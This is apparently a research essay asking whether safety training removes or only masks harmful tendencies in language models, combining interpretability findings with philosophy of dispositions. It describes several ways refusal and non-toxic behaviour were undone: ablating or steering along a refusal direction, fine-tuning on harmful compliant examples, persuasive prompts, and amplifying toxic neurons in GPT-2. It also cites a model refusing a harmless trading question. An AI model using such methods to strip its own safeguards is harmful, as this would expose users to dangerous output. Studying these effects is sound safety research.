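To test the third condition, researchers take an input that the model gets wrong, correct the information in its activations, and see whether the output improves. For example, Llama3 refused to explain how to "strangle options" to make money, a question about financial trading. If it refused because its activations misrepresent the question as harmful, correcting them should make it answer.

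*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps close equivalents of the first two conditions but drops the third, misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's successes and failures. It also considers Harding's task-relative definition of representation a drawback in a general theory.

That feature seems useful to me for the question of masking. In a model with no harmful tendency, a concept of harm can meet all three conditions for the task of refusing requests, so anyone who claims that the concept survived should specify which task it serves.

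### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao and colleagues went beyond probing and used interventions to separate a model's judgement of harm from its decision to refuse. They studied Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. Chat models like these receive each request inside a template, whose closing tokens mark the end of the user's message. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. Both positions can draw on the whole request, but refusal depended partly on the closing tokens. Without them, Llama3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%, and the other two models also refused less often.

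Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so on ordinary examples a signal for harm looks the same as a signal for refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated them by looking at the models' mistakes. They first computed two centres, the average activation μ₁ for harmful requests that the model refused and μ₂ for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored each mistaken case by

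s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂),

where cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way. A positive score means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly fell on the harmful side, and harmless ones it refused fell on the harmless side. At the end of the template, activations instead grouped by whether the model refused. The harm signal was correct in many mistaken refusals, so in Harding's terms they don't seem to come from misrepresenting harm. Some successful attacks may involve misrepresenting harm, since the harm score was sometimes on the harmless side when a prompt used persuasion to get a model to comply. Other attacks generally suppressed the refusal signal, sometimes while the harm score stayed high.

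The researchers also used the difference between the two centres at each position as a steering direction. Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%, so refusal rates alone could not show that the directions had different effects.

They therefore added the question about whether a request could cause harm. In this reply-inversion task, the correct answer is an agreeable word, "Certainly", for a harmful request and "No" for a harmless one. On harmless requests, such as the one about killing the lights, only steering towards harmfulness changed the answer. On harmful requests, steering away from harmfulness produced "No", but steering away from refusal did not. This is good evidence that the models use the harmfulness direction when they judge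 harm.

Some of the contrast between the two directions may come from which tokens the researchers steered. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token, including the end of the template. The basic separation still seems to hold more widely. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reported the same overall structure in five model families.

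### Recognition of harm in models that comply

Zhao and colleagues' most important result for the masking debate comes from training that makes a model less safe. They collected compliant answers to harmful requests by steering the models away from refusal, then trained the models on 50 to 400 of these examples. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, but their harm scores for those requests barely changed, even with more training examples. The refusal direction also remained usable, since steering along it still made the retrained models refuse harmless requests, though slightly less effectively.

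A model can therefore still recognise harm after it loses safe behaviour, and it seems to keep recognising harm as it acquires safe behaviour. Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-3 through pretraining and the later training that taught it to refuse, and found that a probe for moral content scored 100% at all 25 stages. Perfect scores can hide changes in the representation, and the probe's directions did change. They had settled by the end of pretraining, but supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees. The remaining training barely moved them. Removing the refusal direction from the finished model cut refusals from 25% to zero on his test prompts but hardly affected its moral judgements.

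If a harmful concept can be read from a model's activations both when the model refuses harmful requests and when it complies with them, finding the concept there doesn't tell us whether the model tends to refuse or comply, let alone whether a fix repaired a harmful tendency or masked it.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) appears to conflict with this. It found that harmful fine-tuning for code generation rotated harmfulness-related directions by 54.4 degrees on average, or 20.4 degrees with the paper's defence. But activations can remain separable after a large rotation, as OLMo-3's 40-degree rotation shows. Zhao and colleagues measured whether requests fell closer to the harmful or the harmless centre, which is a less sensitive test than the angle between directions. The training data also differed, so heavier or more specialised training may alter the representation more than theirs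 did.

The harm score also depends on the examples used to compute the centres. On hateful text from an OpenAI moderation dataset, it correctly flagged only 39.5% of cases in Qwen2 and 41.9% in Llama3. Adding a few examples from the same domain to the harmful centre raised both figures above 90%. So the score shows that the models' judgement of harm was stable on fairly direct requests, but we can't assume the same for every kind of harm.

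### Signals for particular kinds of harm

These failures may occur partly because models don't represent all harm along one direction. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues reversed the model's judgement of hateful and violent requests 100% of the time with a direction for that category. A direction for political campaigning worked only 32% of the time, and the average of all the categories' directions worked 52% of the time.

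Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated what is specific to each category from what all harm has in common. They used chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and eleven categories of harm. Their prompts came in closely matched pairs, such as a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes, which removes many of the wording cues that undermine other harm probes. For each category they computed a harm direction v and subtracted the part that lies along the general harm direction g, which has length 1:

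r = v − (v · g)g.

The remainder r is orthogonal to general harm, so at that layer a probe that reads only the general direction would not detect it.

On a version of the reply-inversion task, adding some of these remainders still made models judge harmless requests harmful. The remainders for hate and violence and for adult content each did so in all three models, while those for several other categories had little effect. Again, judging a request harmful did not reliably lead to refusing it. In Qwen, adding the remainder for hate and violence raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time.

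The researchers then added a remainder at one layer and measured general harm in later layers. Although the remainder contained no general harm where they added it, it usually increased general harm there, by more than random orthogonal directions did. This is possible because each layer transforms the stream, so two directions at right angles before a layer may not be at right angles after it.

A probe at one layer can therefore miss a harm signal that becomes readable at a later layer. If a safety fix erased the general harm direction at one layer, later layers might rebuild it from the remaining information. Researchers need to test several layers before claiming that a concept is gone. They also need evidence that the model uses the concept before claiming that it has survived.

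Most of this evidence comes from open models with between seven and nine billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in larger ones. Like Park and colleagues, they counted refusals by searching replies for fixed phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This method counts a reply that apologises and then gives full instructions as a refusal, and one that declines in different words as compliance.

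## What is the difference between knowing about harm and being disposed to do it?

A toxicologist knows which substances kill people and in what doses, but has no tendency to poison anyone. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished capacities, which are things a person can do, from tendencies, which are things a person regularly does when the occasion arises. Anyone who tends to do something must be able to do it, but people can do many things that they have no tendency to do. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, give the example of a non-smoker, who can smoke but is not disposed to.

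In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. Finding a representation of harm after a safety fix answers at most the first question.

A wine glass packed in foam will survive a fall, but it is still fragile because the foam only masks its fragility. A toughened glass will survive the same fall because its manufacturer changed the glass itself, and it is no longer fragile. Both glasses would pass a drop test, so the test can't be used to distinguish them. A safety fix changes the model's own weights, much as toughening changes the glass, yet researchers who call the fix a mask are comparing it to foam. Whether that comparison makes sense depends on what it takes to have a disposition.

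### The simple analysis and its counterexamples

The simplest account of dispositions is a conditional:

An object is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the supporters of the view that a thing has a disposition only if it would show it under the relevant stimulus. If that view is right, a model that would refuse every harmful request has no disposition to comply with any of them, whatever its weights contain. Masking would be impossible, because a masked disposition is one that exists but doesn't show under its stimulus.

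C. B. Martin (1994) showed that the simple analysis fails in both directions. A wire is "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined an electro-fink, a device that makes a dead wire live at the moment of contact. The analysis wrongly counts this wire as live before contact, because it would conduct if a conductor touched it. In reverse, the device makes a live wire dead on contact, so the analysis wrongly counts the wire as dead before contact. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that a sufficiently sensitive and fast circuit breaker could be the reversed device.

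Retraining a fixed model on harmful examples may work like the electro-fink. If the model starts to comply with harmful requests, the training may have given it a tendency it did not have before.

Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird (1998) raised a different problem, which Johnston called masking and Bird called an antidote. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but the packing interrupts the process by which a blow would break it, just as an antidote stops a poison from killing. Handfield and Bird compare finks and antidotes using a household fire that would burn the building down if it got too hot. A sprinkler that douses the fire is a fink, because it removes the fire's destructive disposition. Steel plates that drop around the fireplace are an antidote, because the fire burns as before but can't spread. An external filter that deletes a model's harmful replies before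 anyone reads them is like the steel plates, and is the clearest case of masking in AI safety.

There are also mimics, which produce the response without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam tears apart any dish he hears. Similarly, a model might write a hateful sentence because a user asked it to translate one, which is poor evidence of a hateful tendency.

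### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis accepted that finks refute the simple analysis and proposed a replacement in terms of causal bases. A causal basis is a property that, together with the stimulus, causes the response, such as the molecular structure that makes a glass break when struck. Slightly simplified, the reformed analysis is:

An object is disposed to give a particular response to a stimulus if and only if it has an intrinsic property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response if the object underwent the stimulus and kept the property for long enough. No other property of the object would need to contribute to the cause.

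Requiring that x keep B solves the problem of finks. A live wire attached to the reversed device counts as live because it still has the property that would let it conduct, even though it would lose that property on contact.

An intrinsic property is one that an object shares with any exact duplicate, whatever its surroundings. Lewis illustrates this requirement with Willie, a weak pacifist who has a large, violent brother. Anyone who picks a fight with Willie will get hurt, but the dangerous disposition belongs to the brother. Similarly, putting a good filter around a model doesn't make the model itself harmless.

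Lewis requires B to be complete. He considers a glass that has one property needed for breaking but lacks another. The glass isn't fragile before it is struck, even if the blow would supply the missing property and break it. Similarly, the toxic value vectors that survived GPT-2's fix are only part of a causal basis for toxic output, because the model also needs weights that activate them in response to a prompt. If the fix changed those weights enough, GPT-2 has no disposition on Lewis's analysis to write toxic text in response to that prompt, even though the vectors remain.

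Schlosser notes in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that masks are still a problem for the reformed analysis. A glass wrapped in packing material keeps its molecular structure throughout a blow but doesn't break, so the analysis implies that it isn't disposed to break. The table compares the two analyses with what most people would say about each case.

| Case | Is the disposition present? | Simple analysis | Lewis's analysis |
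|---|---|---|---|
| Live wire that a device would make dead on contact | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dead wire that a device would make live on contact | No | Yes | No |
| Fragile glass in packing material | Yes | No | No |
| Styrofoam dish near the man who hates styrofoam | No | Yes | Yes |

Lewis thought masks and mimics show only that people need to describe the stimulus and response more carefully. A poison, for example, is something that kills if swallowed without its antidote. He suggested that choosing between this description and talk of masking might be a matter of "book-keeping". By analogy, "disposed to comply, but masked by refusal training" and "disposed to comply when nothing triggers a refusal" could describe the same model.

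But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a tension in this reply. Lewis held that exact duplicates have the same dispositions. An unpacked duplicate of the packed glass is plainly disposed to break when struck, so the packed glass must be too, and its packing must mask that disposition.

### Can the mask be inside the object?

Comparing a packed glass with an unpacked duplicate works because the packing isn't part of the glass. But a safety fix is part of the model's weights, so any exact duplicate of the fixed model contains the fix too. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can have a disposition if something inside it permanently prevents the disposition from showing.

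Handfield and Bird argue that something inside a person can't mask that person's own disposition. They compare Joon, who can't digest the lactose in milk, with Jim, who can. Joon avoids discomfort by mixing the enzyme lactase into his drinks, but he is still lactose intolerant, and the enzyme is an antidote. Jim's body makes the same enzyme, which breaks down lactose in the same way, yet everyone would say that he isn't lactose intolerant, rather than that his enzyme masks an intolerance.

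If they are right, a change to the weights that reliably stops harmful output has removed the harmful disposition, even if every toxic component survives. Only something external, such as a filter, could mask it. Handfield and Bird consider one exception, suggested by Michael Fara. A person who gets a stomach ache from lemons may still have that disposition shortly after drinking milk, even though the milk will prevent the ache. Because this exception covers only temporary masks, a prompt instruction that affects a model for one conversation could mask a disposition, but a lasting change to the weights could not.

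Others think permanent internal masks are possible. Randolph Clarke recalls a childhood game of American football in which he broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He was able to score, but his own tendency to drop the ball stopped him. Lauren Ashwell describes a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People can swallow the berry safely while the skin is whole, but removing the skin would expose the poison already inside.

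*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applies a similar contrast from Aristotle's ethics to language models. A continent person acts well despite a contrary inclination, whereas a virtuous person has no such inclination, though the two may behave identically. If a model can resemble the continent person, a safety fix could mask a harmful inclination without removing it. The comparison doesn't establish that any model does resemble the continent person, because a person's inner struggle usually shows in other ways, such as effort or regret, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be in a model.

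Sungho Choi objects that internal masks lead to absurd results. Aluminium has the kind of structure that disposes metals to rust, but a layer of oxide on its surface protects it. If internal masks are possible, it seems aluminium is disposed to rust and its oxide masks the disposition. By the same reasoning, healthy birds are disposed to fall out of the sky because they have weight, and their ability to fly masks this disposition. Choi sees no principled way to accept an internal mask in the footballer's case but not in the bird's.

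Kittle (2015) argues in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* that naming a stimulus and a response doesn't pick out a single disposition without also specifying the circumstances. A metal rod that would survive a drop in a kitchen may shatter if dropped at 10 to 20 kelvin. A bird isn't disposed to fall in ordinary air, but it probably is in a vacuum or at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres.

Kittle adds that dispositions differ in strength. If a bird counts as disposed to fly only when it would fly in at least 90% of the relevant cases, it can also be disposed to fall in those cases only if falling in 10% of them is enough. A young footballer might count as disposed to score by scoring on 30% of attempts, and as disposed to drop the ball by dropping it on 20% of runs. Both dispositions can be present, and one can mask the other.

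This approach removes much of the difficulty for language models. For example, some of Dubiński and colleagues' models were disposed to misbehave when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, but had little or no disposition to do so when asked the standard questions. That description is accurate whether or not internal masks are possible.

The dispute matters more when researchers restore harmful output by altering the model. A bird without wings would fall, but that doesn't show that healthy birds are disposed to fall. Similarly, if a model produces harmful output only after someone ablates its refusal direction, that doesn't by itself show that the original model had a masked disposition to produce it. A developer who releases a model's weights still has good reason to worry about such results, because anyone can make the same alteration.

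### Which object has the disposition?

Some of the disagreement about masking arises because people are talking about different objects. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium large enough to melt down, with boron rods that a fail-safe mechanism will drop into it if radiation rises. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the combination of uranium, rods and a working fail-safe is not. Likewise, a chat service made up of a model and a reliable filter may have no disposition to give users harmful replies, although the model inside it does. If someone steals the weights, only the model's disposition matters, because the filter doesn't come with them.

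One might apply the same reasoning inside the model and say that the toxic components have the harmful disposition and the refusal machinery around them masks it. Handfield and Bird discuss this idea using a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display and a similarly limited memory. Its processor can add numbers of any length, so one might say that the calculator is really disposed to add all numbers but is limited by its display and memory.

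One objection, called the privileging problem, is that treating the processor's disposition as the whole calculator's requires a principled reason. The processor and memory together have a different disposition, and there is not yet a reason to favour the processor alone over the combination. The behaviour also belongs to the whole device, because a processor without memory may be unable to add long numbers.

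A claim that a safety fix left the "real" tendency in place faces the same problem. A toxic value vector can't produce an insult without the rest of GPT-2, and the mechanisms behind refusal are as much a part of a chat model as the mechanisms they suppress. Handfield and Bird allow that the problem may be solvable, perhaps by looking at how a brain is organised or how it evolved. In a language model, a solution would depend partly on whether the mechanisms are separate enough to identify one as the source of harm and another as the block.

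### Dispositions come in degrees

Dispositions come in degrees. A wine glass, for example, is more fragile than a coffee mug. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that conditional analyses do not easily account for such comparisons. They also raise the problem of Achilles' heels. A sturdy block of concrete isn't fragile, even if it would break when it landed on one corner at exactly the right angle. A language model that is safe except in response to one strange string of characters is in a similar position.

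On their own account, an object is disposed to give response M in circumstances C if it would give M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. The context determines how large that proportion must be. A fragile glass would break in most of the cases where something strikes it, including many where it isn't packed, so packing it in the actual case doesn't stop it from being fragile. The concrete block would break in very few cases. One object is more disposed than another to give the response if it would do so in a larger proportion of cases.

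Each case must be very specific, and Vetter argues in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that it must be maximally specific. For a language model, the wording of a request is therefore only part of a case, which also includes the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and the random draws that select each word. These details can have large effects. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five models with five persona instructions and found that the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores for trust and the choice of model for 21%.

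Counting the cases is also a serious difficulty for the account, because there are infinitely many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that anyone could set a non-arbitrary standard for comparing such sets. Testing a language model on a finite sample of prompts avoids the infinity, but someone still has to decide how much each kind of prompt should count.

Suppose that a fixed model gives 0 harmful replies to 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9 to 10 hostile prompts, which someone wrote to get around the fix. If every prompt counts equally, the rate of harmful replies is 9/1,010, or about 0.9%. If the ordinary and hostile classes count equally, the rate is the average of 0% and 90%, or 45%. More generally, if p₁ is the rate on ordinary prompts, p₂ the rate on hostile prompts, and w the weight given to hostile prompts, then

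overall rate = (1 − w)p₁ + wp₂.

Nothing about the model has changed between 0.9% and 45%. The only difference is w.

The choice of w can even determine whether a fix made a model better or worse. Suppose that the same model, before its fix, gave harmful replies to 4% of ordinary prompts and 50% of hostile ones. With every prompt counted equally, the fix lowered the overall rate from about 4.5% to 0.9%. With the two classes counted equally, it raised the rate from 27% to 45%. The two rates are equal when

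0.04(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.9w,

which gives w = 1/11. If hostile prompts deserve more than one-eleventh of the weight, the fix made the model more disposed to harm.

The right value of w depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to predict how often ordinary users will see harmful replies should weight prompts by how often people send them. A developer worried about a determined attacker should give most of the weight to hostile prompts, because the attacker will keep using whichever ones work. Reporting the rate for each class is usually more informative than combining the rates.

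The sample sizes matter too. If a model gives no harmful replies to 1,000 randomly chosen ordinary prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 harmful replies in a million conversations. With only 10 hostile prompts, the true rate of harmful replies to such prompts could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Researchers who measure bad behaviour in AI systems face the same choice of conditions. *Propensity Inference* (2026) studied how features of a model's situation affect its unsanctioned behaviour. The researchers designed their test environments to elicit such behaviour, and acknowledge that this makes the environments less typical and might change how models behave. Their results are therefore better evidence about what affects bad behaviour than about how common it is in normal use.

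### Can evidence from inside the model replace behavioural tests?

Looking for a disposition inside the model could help because behavioural tests can cover only a small share of possible conditions, but Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal evidence isn't enough. Their example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for practical purposes. Both states can guide what a system does, and a probe could easily detect either one. Philosophers tell them apart by how behaviour changes with circumstances, because acceptance, unlike belief, varies with the practical stakes. A probe trained on a fixed set of examples would probably miss this difference.

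An active representation of poison might likewise help a model refuse a request, answer a medical question or assist a poisoner.

Behaviour in a limited range of tests doesn't settle the matter either. Zare notes that the same safe reply could come from a stable representation of the relevant value, a refusal mechanism, a cue that the model associates with being tested, or deliberate deception. Millière (2025) argues in *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* that current methods mostly reinforce shallow behavioural dispositions, which leaves models vulnerable when the norms they have learned conflict. Zare proposes intervening on the model's internal states and comparing the model with a control system that behaves the same in tests but acquired that behaviour in a different way.

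Zare also separates an agent's understanding of a situation from its response. A toxicologist might help a poisoner by mistake because someone lied about what a chemical is for, which wouldn't show any willingness to poison people. The persuasive prompts that moved Zhao and colleagues' harm score to the harmless side may have misled language models in the same way. A model that complies with such a prompt is disposed to give harmful answers when someone deceives it. That is a safety problem, but a different one from being disposed to help with requests it represents as harmful.

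### Working definitions for a language model

Retained ability is the easiest of the three ideas to define precisely. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour that scores well above a baseline on average, across a range of questions and prompts, and persists when the wording changes slightly. A capability is latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. A similar definition works for harmful behaviour after a safety fix.

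- **Retained knowledge:** the fixed model still carries information about a harmful subject and uses it for at least one task, such as recognising or refusing harmful requests.
- **Retained ability:** some range of prompts or some steering gets the fixed model to produce usable harmful output without further training.
- **Retained disposition:** under stated conditions, the fixed model produces harmful output more often than a control model that never had the harmful tendency, and it does so because of a causal basis that remains from before the fix.

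A fix masks a harmful tendency if the model still has the disposition but something blocks it under test conditions. If the block is part of the weights, the stated conditions must include some in which the block fails without anyone altering the model. Otherwise the model would be like the healthy bird, and there would be no reason to say it has the disposition.

The phrase "remains from before the fix" rules out a case Lewis describes. When something strikes a glass, the glass might lose one causal basis for fragility and immediately gain another. It would break, but not because of the fragility it had before the blow. Retraining could likewise replace one basis for a model's harmful behavior with another, so a model that becomes harmful after retraining hasn't necessarily kept its old disposition.

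Under these definitions, knowledge isn't entirely separate from dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the view that believing something means having suitable dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. On that view, a model's knowledge that arsenic is poisonous consists of dispositions to answer questions about arsenic correctly, warn people about it and perhaps refuse some requests. None of these is a disposition to help a poisoner, so the toxicologist and the poisoner still differ.

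Vetter holds that a disposition is a kind of possibility that comes in degrees, so the line between ability and disposition is not sharp. An object is disposed to break if it breaks in a large enough share of the relevant cases. By that standard, a model that produces harmful output in a few cases would have the ability to do so, but it would be disposed to do so only if it did so in enough of them. When Lee and colleagues amplified a few components of GPT-2 after its fix, toxic output returned, which is evidence that the model had retained the ability. Whether it is disposed to write toxic text depends on how often it would do so without that intervention, and the survival of the components doesn't show how often that is.

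## What did researchers find inside models trained away from toxic or partisan text?

Lee and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 are the main source of the claim that safety training bypasses a harmful tendency without removing it. Slightly earlier experiments on much simpler tasks had suggested that further training seldom removes abilities a model already has.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count how often a letter appears in a string. The models first learned mainly to count a's, and fine-tuning then taught them to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a's as before and adding one.

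Models with little earlier practice at counting b's seem to have used this shortcut, because they did well only on strings where the pattern held. Jain and colleagues called the added step a wrapper. After gentle fine-tuning, removing 5 to 15 neurons made these models better at counting a's again and worse at counting b's. In most settings, a linear probe could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations.

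They then retrained the models to count a's and compared them with a control model that had originally learned to count b's. Models that had once counted a's became accurate again within 100 to 3,000 training steps. The control needed about 4,500 steps and became accurate only at the higher of two learning rates.

A second experiment used language models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues used three methods to train them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Their control model had never been trained on a story with a twist. The table gives the share of stories that an automatic classifier labeled as containing a twist, for fixes made at the higher learning rate.

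| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Fixed by filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fixed by filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second fix offers the fairest comparison because only it brought twists down to the control's level. Twists came back faster in that model than they appeared in the control. The samples may have been small, since nearly every percentage is a multiple of one-sixteenth. With 16 stories per cell, the gap after 30 steps would be nine stories against five. The training losses are stronger evidence for the same conclusion, since the fixed models' losses fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

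These results are good evidence that the fixed models kept something useful for writing twists, but it is less clear that they kept a tendency to write them. Jain and colleagues define a model as having a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right answer, whatever the model then writes. They also describe recognising twists as necessary for modelling stories, so a model could keep that ability for reasons unrelated to writing twists.

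### Training GPT-2 on preferences

Lee and colleagues moved from artificial tasks to toxic language. They used DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to train on people's preferences without reinforcement learning. Each training example has a prompt w, a preferred continuation y₊ and a rejected continuation y₋. Here the preferred continuation was non-toxic and the rejected one was toxic. Training minimises the loss

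L = −E[log σ(β log P − β log N)],

where P = π(y₊ | w) / π_ref(y₊ | w) and N = π(y₋ | w) / π_ref(y₋ | w).

π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. P therefore measures how much more likely the non-toxic continuation has become, and N does the same for the toxic one. E is the average over examples, σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a constant, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.1.

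Before training, P and N are both 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the non-toxic continuation and halves that of the toxic one, the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss depends only on the probabilities of text, so it doesn't reward a model for removing the parts that produce toxic words or for keeping them.

The researchers built 24,576 pairs of non-toxic and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The non-toxic continuation was the one GPT-2 found most likely, and they produced the toxic one by guiding GPT-2 with their toxicity probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

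They then tested the model on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic continuations from language models. Its average toxicity score, from an automatic classifier, fell from 0.453 to 0.208, though it became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The test prompts were very different from the Wikipedia sentences, so the effect of the training was not limited to encyclopedia text.

### How the toxicity fell

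DPO barely changed the weights. Weight vectors throughout the model, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, pointed in almost the same direction before and after training, with cosine similarities above 0.99.

DPO did change how strongly toxic prompts activated those vectors. For the most toxic ones, it lowered the average coefficients mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ), where σ is again the MLP block's activation function and x is the vector entering the block. The keys kᵢ were almost the same as before, so the drop had to come mainly from changes in x.

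Lee and colleagues describe this geometrically. Each key has an activation region, the set of vectors x for which its coefficient is positive:

γ(k) = {x : σ(x · k) > 0}.

On toxic prompts, GPT-2's residual stream used to pass through the regions belonging to toxic keys. After DPO it had moved in a fairly consistent direction, away from those regions. They call this movement an offset:

δ = x_after − x_before.

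The offset seemed to come from small changes to value vectors in earlier layers, even though most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to δ. They could still produce the offset because most neurons are inactive on any given text, and GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons slightly negative coefficients. If training moves a value vector by −0.01 along δ and its coefficient is −0.1, the neuron adds (−0.1) × (−0.01) = +0.001 along δ. These small contributions add up across the nearly 78,000 value vectors before layer 19, where one of the most toxic vectors sits.

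This differs from the wrappers in the counting models, where a few neurons accounted for most of the effect. Lee and colleagues suspect DPO's frozen reference model is responsible, because it discourages large departures from the original. They didn't test this, and a very low learning rate and a short training run would also have kept the changes small.

### Bringing the toxicity back

If DPO had only steered the residual stream around toxic vectors that still worked, making those vectors easier to activate should bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues edited the DPO-trained model so that a few toxic components responded more strongly. Its toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the original model's 0.453, and it predicted ordinary text no worse than before. This is their main evidence that DPO bypassed the toxic capability.

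The researchers report the edit only for the DPO-trained model, so there is no control, and the published scores don't show how much of the reduction in toxicity from DPO training survived. Amplifying parts that promote swear words would probably make any model that contains them swear more, including the original GPT-2. If the same edit would have raised the original's score from 0.453 to 0.7, the DPO-trained model would be about a third less toxic than the original under the same treatment, and much of the reduction would have survived. If the edit would have left the original near 0.453, it cancelled the reduction completely.

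The conference version of the study adds the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, with less dramatic results. DPO lowered the model's toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138. Two edits raised it to 0.217 and 0.244, restoring 36% and 48% of the toxicity DPO had removed. Lee and colleagues again don't report results for an edited version of the original model.

The mechanism also differed in Llama 2, where each value vector's coefficient is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. DPO reduced both numbers for the toxic vectors, but the earlier layers didn't show the pattern of shifts found in GPT-2. The term "bypassed" therefore describes at least two different internal changes, and the edit restored all the lost toxicity only in GPT-2.

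### Toxic neurons explain little of the effect

Lee later helped test his explanation directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025). The team took four models from before DPO and set the activations of each model's 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, changing nothing else. (A neuron here is one key and value pair.) This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

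The estimated share of the toxicity reduction that comes from toxic neurons depends on the method. Earlier versions of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* and *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO*, put it at 31.8% and 4.9% respectively. All of these estimates are too low for toxic neurons to be the main cause.

Most of the effect came from small shifts spread over all the MLP neurons. If w is the probe's toxicity direction, neuron i pushes the residual stream towards toxicity by

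mᵢ(vᵢ · w).

DPO left the value vectors nearly unchanged, so it changed each neuron's contribution to toxic output mainly by changing the neuron's activation, mᵢ. That contribution fell for between 52% and 58% of neurons and rose for the rest. The total fell because the decreases outweighed the increases.

Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether the value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its coefficient was positive or negative before DPO. In two of the groups, the product mᵢ(vᵢ · w) was positive before DPO, which means the neurons pushed towards toxicity, and DPO mostly weakened this effect. Neurons in the other two groups had a negative product, so they already pushed away from toxicity, and DPO made them do so more strongly.

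The table combines their scores on this basis. Its last three columns give the reduction from changing only the named neurons in the original model, as a percentage of DPO's reduction.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | 256 most toxic neurons | Both groups that pushed towards toxicity | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 98% | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 12% | 85% |
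| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% | 62% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% | 63% | 117% |

Some totals exceed 100% because the four groups leave out the neurons that DPO moved in the wrong direction. GPT-2's scores differ from those in the original study because Yang and colleagues used a different toxicity classifier.

The researchers also adjusted activations in models that had not been trained with DPO, without using anything from DPO. Changing the coefficients of about 55% of neurons by 1%, each in the direction that reduces toxicity, lowered toxicity scores at least as much as DPO did. This shows that very small changes can add up to a large effect on behaviour. The edited models did somewhat worse on a measure of how closely their text matched real Wikipedia continuations.

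These findings also weaken the argument from Lee and colleagues' edit, because amplifying a few toxic neurons can bring back toxic text even if reducing the activity of those neurons was only a small part of how DPO made such text less common.

### Is the distributed change a mask or a repair?

Yang and colleagues still favor the masking interpretation. They argue that because DPO spreads its changes so thinly, harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked", and a small disruption anywhere in the network could bring them back. They infer this from the mechanism and did not test it by disrupting the DPO-trained models. It is also plausible that a fix spread over a hundred thousand neurons is harder to undo by accident than one that depends on ten, because damage to any one part removes little of it.

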